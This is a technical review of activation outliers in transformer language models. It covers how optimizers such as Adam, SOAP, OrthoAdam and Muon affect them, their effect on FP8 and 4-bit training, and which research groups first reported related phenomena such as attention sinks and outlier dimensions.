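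Rounding could still matter for gradients during training, so the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one for every read and write. Both matched the ordinary model's loss, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

With the shared rotation, the heavy tails moved to the coordinates in which the blocks compute, but with independent rotations, only small tails appeared there. The outliers thus seem to require many layers to share the axes along which Adam scales the weights.

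Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the likely cause by elimination, since it was the strongest axis-dependent operation left among their candidates. They wrote that they "cannot claim to have conclusively put the blame on Adam" and that an unidentified mechanism might also contribute. They mentioned further experiments but decided not to run them.

### Training without Adam

In a later blog post, two researchers trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. SGD with momentum averages recent gradients but doesn't scale each parameter's update separately. Excess kurtosis passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. The SGD run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

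One tiny model on very simple text is too little evidence to call this conclusive, as the post does. The runs also differed greatly in length, so the comparison doesn't isolate Adam's per-parameter scaling. The researchers list how Adam aligns features with coordinates as an open question.

Larger experiments point the same way. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models of 130 million parameters on web text. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70.5 with RMSProp, which scales each parameter as Adam does but doesn't average the gradient. It was 5.0 with SGD with momentum and 3.2 with SGD without momentum. Given eight times as much training, SGD with momentum reached a lower perplexity than Adam, 25.3 compared with 26.6, so a model can do well without the outliers.

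To avoid a difference in training speed, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) compared SGD and Adam on a simple image classifier, where the two converge about equally fast (*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*). SGD again produced weaker outliers than Adam, though this network, unlike a transformer, has no attention.

### Do outlier dimensions encode word frequency?

Other researchers have asked what the outliers do. In 2022, Puccetti and co-authors found that outlier values in hidden layers tend to be larger for more frequent input tokens, a link that weakens in later layers. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, summarize that result and examine the last layer of eight newer models. They ran 50,000 Wikipedia passages through each model and counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its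 median value was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer.

The models had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions. In Pythia 12B, setting all 36 to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Zeroing 36 random dimensions had practically no effect. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outlier dimensions, the model predicted 195 different tokens, chose "the" for 15,272 of the passages, and was right 4.7% of the time.

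This suggests that the outlier dimensions raise the probability of common words, while the other coordinates outweigh them when a rarer word fits better. This doesn't hold for every model, since zeroing the outlier dimensions barely changed accuracy in OPT-13B or Gemma 9B. Puccetti's team had seen the opposite effect in BERT, which seemed to predict frequent tokens more often without its outlier dimensions. Macocco and colleagues think the discrepancy may come from BERT's different architecture and different criteria for outliers.

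Frequency and Adam are compatible explanations for outlier dimensions. Frequency could explain why a model needs a large value that favors common words, but not why that value lies along one coordinate instead of in a direction at some other angle to the axes. Adam could explain that alignment. Macocco and colleagues also connect the outliers to large gains and biases in the final normalization, which, like Adam, act on each coordinate separately.

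Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier channels are an artifact of the optimizer and don't represent anything meaningful in the text. Zeroing the last-layer outliers damages the model, which seems to count against this view, but that damage doesn't show that the outliers carry information about the text. Setting massive activations to zero also does serious damage, yet replacing them with constants does almost none.

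### Changing the block or the optimizer

He and colleagues tried to prevent outliers without slowing training. Their kurtosis isn't comparable with Anthropic's, because they first compute the typical size of each coordinate across tokens and then measure how uneven those sizes are. Their kurtosis is 1 when all coordinates are equally large and approaches the number of coordinates as one becomes much larger than the rest.

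Like Elhage and colleagues, they found that outliers persist with simpler kinds of normalization. In fact, the version with no learned gains had the highest kurtosis. Removing normalization entirely had a much larger effect. Their Outlier Protected block replaces it with

- a factor below 1 on each block's output, roughly one over the square root of the depth, which keeps the residual stream from growing too fast;
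- QK normalization or another limit on attention logits, without which training became unstable;
- an optional rescaling of the input to the feed-forward block's non-linear function.

When trained on books, 1.2-billion-parameter models reached a perplexity of 13.9 with either ordinary blocks or Outlier Protected blocks. In 7-billion-parameter models, the two designs had matching loss, but kurtosis exceeded 600 with ordinary blocks and stayed below 10 with Outlier Protected blocks. The 7-billion-parameter models were trained on only 6 billion tokens, but a 1.2-billion-parameter run on 90 billion tokens gave similar results.

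He et al. link outliers to hidden states that become too similar across tokens. If X is the activation matrix, with one row per token, then XXᵀ compares tokens and XᵀX compares coordinates. The squared entries of the two matrices have the same sum, which is large when all tokens look alike. Outliers are one way for XᵀX to have a large sum, because kurtosis depends on its diagonal.

In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the highest kurtosis (over 1,000) also had the most similar tokens (average correlation above 0.8). But the identity doesn't imply outliers. If every token had the same hidden state and all its coordinates were equal, the off-diagonal entries would account for the large sum and kurtosis would be 1. The argument isn't fully rigorous, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

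The optimizer experiments bear more directly on Adam. A lower learning rate reduced outliers, and so did a larger ε, which makes Adam scale updates more evenly across parameters. At 7 billion parameters, raising ε to 10⁻⁵ kept kurtosis below 10 even with ordinary blocks, but the model learned much more slowly.

The SOAP optimizer did better. It rotates the gradient into a basis learned from earlier gradients, applies Adam there and rotates the step back. In a 125-million-parameter model with ordinary blocks, replacing AdamW with SOAP lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. Combining SOAP with the Outlier Protected block lowered kurtosis to 1.2, and these models also lost less accuracy in 8-bit arithmetic. Because changing either the block or the optimizer helped, He and colleagues attribute extreme outliers to the combination of pre-norm blocks and optimizers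 that scale each parameter separately.

Kaul and colleagues took a simpler approach with OrthoAdam. OrthoAdam gives each parameter matrix a fixed random rotation, applies that rotation to the gradient, runs Adam in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. They combined it with Miller's off-by-one softmax, which lets a head's attention weights sum to less than one. In an initial comparison, this softmax reduced the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%, a clearer success than Xiao and colleagues had in their earlier test.

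The table gives average kurtosis in models of 130 million parameters. Perplexity changed by at most 0.2 in each family.

| Change | GPT-2 style, first token | GPT-2 style, other tokens | Llama 2 style, first token | Llama 2 style, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Off-by-one softmax | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
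| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

Results from the GPT-2-style models suggest that the two kinds of extreme value have different causes. The softmax mainly affects the first token, where massive activations occur, and the optimizer mainly affects the other tokens. But OrthoAdam alone had no effect in the Llama-style model, and Kaul and colleagues' claim that the two phenomena are unrelated doesn't explain that.

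Normalization with one gain per coordinate can also produce outliers, even under an optimizer that doesn't favor any axis. In a separate test with the new softmax, OrthoAdam gave a kurtosis of 3.0 when RMSNorm had a single gain and 381 when it had one gain per coordinate. Adam gave 230 with per-coordinate gains. The Anthropic experiments had shown that outliers can also appear without such gains.

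He and colleagues credit the Anthropic work with the same finding about normalization and a similar result from random rotations. Kaul and colleagues cite it only for ruling out numerical precision as a cause. They don't mention its provisional conclusion about Adam, although they reach much the same one.

### Models trained with Muon

Muon should avoid Adam's problem in principle. If a gradient matrix factors into UΣVᵀ, Muon's step is approximately UVᵀ, and rotating the gradient by R rotates the step the same way, to RUVᵀ. However, *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that engineers typically leave embeddings and biases to Adam, and embeddings write directly to the residual stream.

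The largest reported reduction comes from *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which combined Muon with single-gain RMSNorm and a learned projection that spreads out the large values coming from the embeddings. The resulting 1.4-billion-parameter model had an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with about 1,819 for a standard model trained with Adam. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that the optimizer's effect has to be separated from the architecture's. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* does this in part by testing Muon without Adam and without the other two changes. This gave an excess kurtosis of 361, about a fifth of the standard model's but still far from zero.

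In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with up to six optimizers. They measured the ratio of the largest to the median activation at the input to the final layer. Models trained with Muon consistently had the lowest ratio, and a higher learning rate raised the ratio for every optimizer.

Shampoo had the highest ratio, even though it also rotates gradients into a learned basis and He and colleagues recommend it for reducing outliers. The two teams may have measured different things. He and colleagues tested a close relative of Shampoo, tracked outliers throughout the network, and found that extreme outliers rarely occur in the final layers. Still, Shampoo's high ratio shows that a rotation-equivariant optimizer can leave large outliers in at least one place.

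Switching to Muon for fine-tuning seems to help little. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SigLIP2, an image encoder that Google had pre-trained with AdamW, and found that large outliers remained with Muon. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Muon and Adam in fine-tuning. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four benchmarks, slightly lower with Adam on two, and practically tied on two. Muon doesn't favor any axis, so its updates have no particular tendency to move a feature off the coordinate where Adam put it.

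Chavan and colleagues trace the remaining outliers to the largest singular values of the weight matrices. In the fifth layer of SigLIP2, the strongest singular direction supplied 93% of the largest activation's magnitude, compared with 5% in the older CLIP. They attribute the increase to longer training with AdamW, but the models also differ in data and training method. A large singular value explains only the size of an outlier. The outlier falls on one coordinate only if the matching output direction also lines up with that coordinate, since otherwise its magnitude would spread over many.

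Teams have since adopted Muon for much larger models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among those pre-trained with it. Park, Vlassis and their colleagues measured models only up to 1.5 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether Muon's advantage holds for the larger ones.

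## How did tracing activation outliers help training at 8 bits and below?

Extreme activations matter in practice mainly because they make low-precision arithmetic less accurate. Chips multiply 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, but an 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, and a single outlier can stretch the range so far that few of those values are left for the other activations. Engineers first ran into this problem when they tried to run finished models in 8 bits, and they met a harder version of it when they tried to train models in 8 bits.

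### One scale for many numbers

The INT8 format holds whole numbers from −127 to 127. To convert a tensor (an array of numbers, such as the activations entering a layer) to INT8, software divides every entry by the same step size and rounds. The step must be large enough for the biggest entry to fit, so one extreme value makes the rounding coarser for all the others.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter baseline whose largest activation was 3,818. Mapping that value to 127, the largest signed 8-bit integer, gives a step of about 30, so every value under 15 rounds to zero. The median value in Llama 2 7B is 0.2, so at that step almost everything except the massive activations would round to zero.

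Floating-point formats space their values unevenly, with small gaps near zero and large gaps far from it. The 8-bit format E4M3 has one sign bit, four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, which gives eight evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. Its largest value is 448. If software scales 3,818 down to 448, the smallest nonzero number the format can represent corresponds to about 0.017, and only values below about 0.008 become zero. A value of 0.2 is stored with an error of at most 4%. The E5M2 format has one more exponent bit and one fewer mantissa bit, so its range is wider and its steps are coarser. Training software commonly uses E4M3 in the forward pass and E5M2 for gradients.

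FP8 can therefore represent a large value if the scale allows for it. Finding a tensor's largest entry before multiplying takes an extra pass over the data, so many systems use delayed scaling, which sets the scale from the largest values of earlier steps. Suppose the largest entry over the last 1,024 steps was 100 and a value of 3,818 appears. The old scale would map it to about 17,100, far above the maximum of 448, so the conversion clips it and the model computes with 100 instead. The record then contains 3,818 for the next 1,024 steps, and during that time the smallest nonzero value FP8 can represent in that tensor is 38 times larger than before.

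Normalization reduces the problem in many places. After RMSNorm, the largest massive value in Llama 2 7B is about 55, so even INT8 would have a step of only 0.43, compared with a typical coordinate of 1 for ordinary tokens. But a standard feed-forward block has no normalization between the activation function and the W_down matrix that follows it, so outliers there reach the multiplication at full size.

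### From running models to training them

LLM.int8(), a 2022 method by Tim Dettmers and co-authors, made large trained models usable in 8 bits by treating outliers separately. It splits each matrix multiplication in two and adds the results. Coordinates with a value above a threshold, usually 6, go into a small 16-bit multiplication, and the rest go into an INT8 one. If the remaining values stay below 6, adjacent INT8 values are about 0.05 apart, so a value of 0.2 rounds to 0.19 instead of zero.

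He et al. tried to remove the outliers during training instead. They trained 125-million-parameter models in ordinary precision, then converted them to INT8. The conversion raised perplexity from 16.00 to 63.4 with the default recipe, but only from 14.71 to 14.87 with their Outlier Protected block, the SOAP optimizer, no dropout and a higher learning rate.

| Block | Optimizer settings | Kurtosis | Perplexity, 16/32-bit | Perplexity, INT8 |
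|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | Default | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Pre-norm | SOAP, tuned | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention | Default | 4.5 | 15.63 | 16.2 |
| Gated attention | AdamW, tuned | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 |
| Outlier Protected | Default | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP, tuned | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

The figure of 63.4 is noisy, with a standard deviation of 50.1 over three random choices of the data that set the INT8 range. The other rows vary far less. Changing the block alone, with default settings, cut the damage from 47 points to 0.4. Kurtosis predicts the damage only loosely. The pre-norm model broke down with a kurtosis of 25.6, while the gated model lost about two points at 28.8.

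These models were never trained in 8 bits. Training is harder than inference because every linear layer needs three matrix multiplications instead of one. The first computes the output from the input X and the weights W, and the other two combine the gradient with respect to that output with W and with X. Rounding errors in any of them feed into the next step. Weight updates are also too small to add directly to weights stored in 8-bit floating point (FP8). Near 0.1, neighbouring values in the FP8 format E4M3 are about 0.008 apart, so an update of 0.0003 would be rounded away. Engineers therefore keep a more precise master copy of the weights and convert it to FP8 at each step.

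FP8 training also needed new hardware. According to a post from the PyTorch software library, NVIDIA, ARM and Intel introduced the format in a 2022 paper, and it became practical when NVIDIA's Hopper chips added circuits for it, which could more than double training speed. In 2023, Peng and co-authors trained language models in FP8 on up to 100 billion tokens without the problems that later appeared in longer runs.

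### Outliers that appear after 200 billion tokens

Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens. With standard FP8 and delayed scaling, the loss matched that of a BF16 run until about 200 billion tokens, then diverged. They logged the largest activation in each layer over 50 consecutive steps. These maxima were stable early in training, but after 200 billion tokens large values appeared sporadically, which is the case delayed scaling handles worst.

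The team traced the outliers to SwiGLU, the product of W_up h and SiLU(W_gate h) in Llama's feed-forward blocks. Each intermediate coordinate uses one row of each matrix, w₁ from W_up and w₂ from W_gate. If w₁ and w₂ point the same way, the output can grow with the square of the input, as in the quadratic amplifier behind massive activations. The two factors are rarely large together if the rows are unrelated. In a channel that produced outliers, the correlation between w₁ and w₂ was low at first and rose steeply between 125 and 210 billion tokens, while their norms also grew. The loss started to degrade at about the same time.

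Fishman and colleagues also offer a proof that weight decay aligns the two vectors. At a stationary point of the loss, and if the sigmoid inside SiLU is nearly flat for every input, they derive w₁ = Aw₂ and w₂ = Aw₁ for a symmetric matrix A, and conclude that w₁ equals w₂ or −w₂. The last step has a gap, because if A is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) satisfy both equations but are at right angles. The equations do force the vectors to have equal length, and perfect right angles may be rare. The proof also assumes a stationary point, and large training runs stop well before reaching one. The measured correlation is therefore better evidence for the alignment than the proof.

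The run converged when the team kept the output of SwiGLU in BF16 and left the rest of the FP8 setup unchanged. This is the strongest evidence that the fault was at the SwiGLU output, because it rules out the attention blocks and RMSNorm as the main cause.

Their permanent fix, Smooth-SwiGLU, gives each intermediate coordinate its own scale. It

1. finds the largest value in each channel;
2. multiplies the channel by a factor that brings it to a common size;
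3. converts the result to FP8;
4. divides by the same factor after the conversion.

The factors cancel, so the network still computes the same function and the outliers remain, but they no longer share a scale with ordinary values. After training, engineers can fold the factors into the weight matrices without adding overhead. The finished FP8 model scored 68.4% on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, compared with 68.3% for BF16, and their perplexities on Wikipedia text were nearly equal (5.55 and 5.59).

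The team also stored both of Adam's running averages in FP8. The average of squared gradients needed E5M2 because Adam divides by its square root, which gives the smallest entries the largest effect. In a 100-million-parameter test, no other pairing of the two formats matched the baseline. Storing the averages in FP8 and the master copy of the weights in 16 bits cut memory per device from 63 to 44 gigabytes.

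*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), a study of hidden instability at reduced precision, leaves open whether FP8 training with Smooth-SwiGLU is equivalent to BF16 training or only stable enough for the runs tested. The explanation is also incomplete, because a quadratic activation function can apparently be harmless if the rest of the network keeps its inputs under control. In *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025), Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 420 billion tokens with another quadratic function, xIELU. The model showed no sign of divergence, and its kurtosis was orders of magnitude below that of a standard Llama model.

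### Smaller tiles in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a large mixture-of-experts model released at the end of 2024, in FP8 without a new activation function. *TWEO* (2025), a paper on training without extreme outliers, describes two parts of DeepSeek's method. DeepSeek kept the embeddings, the final output layer and the normalization steps in BF16 or FP32 because these are prone to outliers. Elsewhere, it divided tensors into small tiles or blocks and gave each its own scale.

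If each tile has its own scale and covers 128 of the 4,096 coordinates in one token's hidden state, two massive activations degrade at most two of that token's 32 tiles and affect no other token. With one scale for the whole tensor, they would affect every value in the batch. Tiles work wherever the outlier appears, so a team can use them without knowing which block produces outliers or why. That makes it hard to tell from the design alone whether published research on outliers shaped it.

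Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that computing many scales adds overhead to every multiplication, which reduces the speed gain from FP8. They wanted to use a single delayed scale per tensor and to compute the attention scores, which earlier recipes had left in BF16, in FP8 too.

### Designing the outliers out

Using one scale per tensor remained attractive but risky, as a failure in a real training run shows. *Apertus* (2025) describes switching the 8-billion-parameter version of an open multilingual model to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. Throughput rose by 26%, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second per GPU, and the loss immediately rose by about 0.01. Training then looked stable for 300 billion tokens until the loss climbed substantially, and the team rolled back to the higher precision. Outdated scales can't explain the failure, because the software computed scales from the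 current tensor instead of past ones.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues, whose work the Apertus team describes as its own follow-up, started from the Outlier Protected block of He's team. With attention in FP8, training diverged early, and the learned gains in the block's QK normalization exploded, much as they did in Kumo Tabular. Freezing the gains kept training stable until the learning rate began to decay, when it diverged again. Adding a normalization step after each block fixed the second divergence. They call the resulting designs FOG, for "fast and outlier-guarded".

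Every other architecture they tested, including Llama 3 with Smooth-SwiGLU, diverged within 20 billion tokens under the same conditions. In one failed run, the kurtosis of queries, keys and values began to depart from its normal growth at about 3 billion tokens. The gradient norm began jumping consistently only at 12 billion, and the loss diverged near 15 billion. Kurtosis gave an early warning, but this is a single example, and the team recognized the departure by comparing the run with healthy ones.

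They also report that larger models diverge later. Llama 3 failed at 0.7 billion tokens with 390 million parameters, 1.1 billion tokens with 1.5 billion parameters and 6.6 billion tokens with 8 billion parameters. However, those models used different batch sizes and learning rates. Measured in training steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed earlier than the smallest one, at roughly step 1,050 compared with step 1,340. The largest model lasted until about step 3,150, but its peak learning rate was less than a sixth of the smallest model's, so the trend may come from the learning rate as much as from size.

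Other methods also reduce outliers. *TWEO* reports peak activations of at most 20, compared with tens of thousands in its baselines. An ordinary 774-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 178.7 when trained with almost everything in FP8, including the output layer, compared with 14.8 in BF16. This is a harsher test than most FP8 recipes, which leave the output layer in higher precision. *μnit Scaling* (2025) found outliers at the inputs of attention and feed-forward blocks in standard models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, but not in models trained with its scaling rules. It didn't identify how the outliers arise.

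FP8 also works for later stages of training. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports that, compared with BF16, FP8 gives almost identical loss curves, benchmark scores typically within one or two points, and up to 22% faster training.

### Four bits

A 4-bit number has so few possible values that even ordinary variation is hard to represent. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format offers only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. Each block of 16 numbers has its own FP8 scale, and the whole tensor has a 32-bit scale. If the largest value in a block is 3,818, the smallest nonzero value the block can hold is 318, and anything under 159 is rounded to zero. This loss of precision affects only the other 15 values in the block.

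*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, adds a step that spreads outliers before rounding. It flips some signs at random in each group of 16 numbers, then multiplies the group by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +¼ or −¼. A group with one value of 3,818 and 15 zeros becomes 16 values of about ±955, which 4-bit numbers can represent well. As with rotations of the residual stream, applying the transform to both factors of a matrix multiplication leaves the product unchanged. The report cites LLM.int8() and the work of Park's team on outlier-safe training as evidence that outliers still hurt at this precision.

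NVIDIA used 10 trillion tokens to train a 12-billion-parameter model that mixes attention with state-space layers. Its loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 run's for most of training, and the gap widened to just over 1.5% as the learning rate decayed. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, compared with 62.62% for the FP8 model. But it scored 56.7% on coding, compared with 59.5% for FP8.

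Starting from a checkpoint at 3.4 trillion tokens, the team removed the techniques one at a time. Removing the Hadamard transform worsened the loss, and so did removing stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that gradient errors average out. Training diverged when the team put every linear layer in 4 bits. The last few layers caused the failure, so the recipe keeps about 15% of the network in higher precision.

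Later improvements haven't removed that exception. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov et al., 2026) combined the best available techniques, including Hadamard transforms in both backward multiplications. After 1 trillion tokens, the training loss was less than 1.2% above BF16 for an 8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% above it for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. But with all layers in 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. The team suspects a failure of representation that better rounding can't fix. Weaker recipes often looked better at first, and the ranking settled only well past 150 billion tokens.

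### What the diagnosis added

Much of the speed gain comes from hardware. The table compares throughput with that of BF16 for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the figures cover the whole training step, not only the multiplications.

| Model and setup | Speed gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, plain FP8 | 37% | Diverged after about 200 billion tokens |
| Llama 2, SwiGLU output in BF16 | 27% | Converged |
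| Llama 2, Smooth-SwiGLU | 34% | Converged |
| Apertus, FP8 in linear layers | 26% | Rolled back after 300 billion tokens |
| FOG, FP8 in attention too | 35–40% | Matched BF16 Llama for 20 billion tokens |

The fastest setup for Llama 2 failed. After finding the faulty multiplication, the team left its input in BF16 and kept a 27% throughput gain. A more detailed explanation of the failure led to Smooth-SwiGLU, which raised throughput by another 5%. Smooth-SwiGLU uses a finer scale, and the diagnosis allowed the team to apply it in just one place.

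FOG's extra speed is smaller than its headline figure. In the same test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with Smooth-SwiGLU and BF16 attention gained 34% in speed, and the FOG variants were only 1% to 4% faster than that model. Part of that difference may come from their different feed-forward block. At 1.5 billion parameters, the Llama model was slightly faster than all three variants. The main benefit of controlling outliers here is stability with coarse scales and 8-bit attention.

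Finer blocks, rather than outlier control, could explain why low-precision training is stable. DeepSeek-V3's tiles and NVFP4's 16-number blocks limit the damage from any outlier, whatever its cause. None of these teams trained the same model with coarse and with fine scales, each with and without outlier control, so nobody yet knows how much outlier control still helps when blocks are small.

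## Did training teams or interpretability researchers find these problems, and who uses the findings?

Teams trying to train larger or more stable models reported the growth of attention logits and the collapse of attention entropy, the two findings most closely linked to divergence. Attention sinks got their name from work on inference. Researchers who mainly wanted to understand how models work reported the other four: no-op heads, outlier dimensions, massive activations and the privileged basis. Of those four, only the work on the privileged basis came from a group in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network.

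### Idle heads and fragile coordinates in BERT

Researchers studying BERT found two of the patterns before anyone connected them with training failures. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) wanted to know which features of language the model had learned from plain text. For *What Does BERT Look At?*, they ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the base model and recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separator token that marks the end of a text. A passage had at most 128 tokens, two of them separators, so evenly spread attention would have given the separators about 1/64.

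Clark and colleagues guessed that attending to the separator was "a sort of 'no-op'" for heads whose function didn't apply. For example, when one head in layer 8 processed the direct object of a verb, it picked out the verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for always guessing the word at a fixed distance. At words other than nouns, it mostly attended to the separator. They had first considered whether the separator might collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read. Heads would then attend broadly when processing the separator, but more than 90% of the attention from separators went to separators.

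To test the guess, they measured how the loss changes with each attention weight. A head's output is a sum of value vectors times weights, so the derivative for one weight is

∂L/∂αᵢⱼ = vⱼ · ∂L/∂oᵢ

where vⱼ is the value vector of the token that receives the attention and oᵢ is the head's output. From layer 5 onwards this derivative was very small for separators, which means that their value vectors hardly affected the loss. Bondarenko's team later found short value vectors at the same kind of token. The test treats each weight as free to change alone, though. In a real softmax, weight that leaves the separator goes to other tokens, and Xiao and colleagues showed how much damage that can do.

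Clark and colleagues also computed attention entropy, four years before Zhai and colleagues used it to monitor training. They used it to measure how broadly each head spreads its attention. In BERT's last layer, attention from the classification token at the start of each passage had an entropy of 3.89 nats out of a possible 4.85, which made sense because BERT uses that token to make predictions about the whole passage.

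Outlier dimensions have a similar history. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched the LayerNorm step at the end of each BERT layer for coordinates whose learned gain and offset were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. The base model had two such coordinates, 308 and 381, out of 768.

Zeroing the gain and offset of both coordinates in all 12 layers changes 48 of the model's roughly 110 million parameters. The loss rose from 2.30 to 4.53. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, it rose from 1.99 to 7.85, and the model turned even words it could see into nonsense. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates barely changed the loss. Kovaleva and colleagues used pruning only to analyse the model and proposed no remedy. They wrote that it was unclear why the outliers emerge.

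In the team's 2021 results, removing both coordinates after fine-tuning lowered BERT's scores on a set of language tests by between 8.6 and 44.1 points, but removing them before fine-tuning lowered the scores by at most 2.9. BERT could evidently learn to do without them, which fits the later finding that massive activations work as constants, although the two phenomena are different. The team also noticed that Google's and Hugging Face's published copies of the same base model had outliers at different coordinates and with different signs, so the position probably depends on the training run.

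### Seven findings and their origins

| Finding | First clear report | Institution | Stated purpose | Remedy connected with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op heads | Clark and colleagues, 2019 | Stanford, Facebook AI Research | Language analysis | None in the paper; Bondarenko's team later built gates for the same behaviour |
| Outlier dimensions | Kovaleva and colleagues, 2021 | UMass Lowell, University of Copenhagen | Model analysis | None in the paper; LLM.int8() later handled such coordinates in 16 bits |
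| Logit growth | Djolonga and colleagues, 2023 | Google Research | Scaling | QK normalization, from the manuscript by Gilmer's group |
| Entropy collapse | Zhai and colleagues, 2023 | Apple | Training stability | σReparam, in the same paper |
| Privileged basis | Elhage and colleagues, 2023 | Anthropic | Interpretability | None in the post; the papers behind the Outlier Protected block and OrthoAdam cite it |
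| Attention sinks | Xiao and colleagues, 2023 | MIT, Meta AI, Carnegie Mellon, NVIDIA | Inference on long texts | StreamingLLM, in the same paper; the Qwen team's gate cites it |
| Massive activations | Mingjie Sun and colleagues, 2024 | Carnegie Mellon, Meta AI | Model analysis | The Qwen team's gate cites it |

None of the seven papers in the table gives safety as the purpose of the work. Researchers trying to make a model train or run better offered a fix along with their diagnosis, while those analyzing models left the fix for others to find.

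Who first found several of these problems is open to dispute. Shi and colleagues credit Timkey and van Schijndel with first seeing extreme coordinates, in GPT-2 in 2021, but Kovaleva and colleagues reported a similar effect in GPT-2 the same year. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trace massive activations to Dettmers' 2022 work on 8-bit inference, but this conflates them with outlier dimensions. Using Dettmers' definition of an outlier dimension, Mingjie Sun's team found no overlap between the two in Llama 2.

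Shangwen Sun's team also names Kovaleva's outlier dimensions as the early evidence for attention sinks. Clark's would be the more natural paper to cite, because it described the attention pattern itself two years earlier, but it isn't in their reference list.

### What the papers behind the remedies cite

These papers rarely cite mechanistic interpretability research. When they do, it is usually as background or to support something the team had measured itself.

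| Paper and remedy | Interpretability work it cites | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Djolonga and colleagues, QK normalization | None among more than 100 references | – |
| Zhai and colleagues, σReparam | None in the discussion of related work | – |
| Qiu and colleagues, gated attention | Two of about 60 references | Support for the team's own measurements |
| Shi and colleagues, masking of the first token | Two papers on the first token's hidden state | Background |
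| He and colleagues, Outlier Protected block | The Anthropic post on privileged bases | Credit for a result that both groups obtained |
| Kaul and colleagues, OrthoAdam | The same post | Ruling out rounding as a cause |

These counts depend on how the field is defined. They leave out general tools such as the 2017 attribution method by Sundararajan and co-authors, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Djolonga's team cites it, and Clark's team cites it for its gradient measurements. The counts also leave out language researchers such as Elena Voita. The Qwen team cites her 2019 study of specialized attention heads, and counting it would raise the Qwen total to three.

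The two remedies against divergence came more from optimization research. Gilmer's group developed QK normalization, and Zhai's team used earlier work by Gilmer and by Cohen to interpret its own sharpness measurements. Zhai's team preferred to track and control entropy because it is easier to compute than sharpness, which typically requires second derivatives.

The Qwen paper cites two interpretability papers. One is Anthropic's study of induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came next. Qiu and colleagues cite it alongside three other papers for the claim that different heads capture different aspects of a text. Their own experiment also supports this, since forcing all heads to share one gate raised the average gate value from 0.116 to 0.271, so the gates closed less often, and lowered MMLU accuracy from 60.8% to 60.1%. The other, a 2025 paper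 by Yona and co-authors on how models handle repeated tokens, supports the observation that massive activations start in early feed-forward blocks. The reference list omits both BERT papers and the post on privileged bases. The team names Bondarenko's gates for quantization as the closest earlier work and also credits Xiao, Mingjie Sun and Miller.

The Qwen team's decision to study gates came from experiments with Switch Heads, an earlier architecture that uses a gate to let each token choose among several sets of attention matrices. When the team reduced the choice to a single set, leaving only the gate, perplexity was 5.81, compared with 6.03 for ordinary attention. None of the four versions with several sets did better than 5.82. This suggested that most of the improvement came from the gate, and the team went on to analyze sinks.

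Research on massive activations gave Qiu and colleagues something to test. Gates and sandwich normalization both reduced these activations and made training more stable, so the team tried limiting every block's output, first to between −300 and 300 and then to between −100 and 100. Training was still unstable at a learning rate of 0.008. They concluded that large values in the residual stream can't be the only cause.

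### What engineers use the findings for

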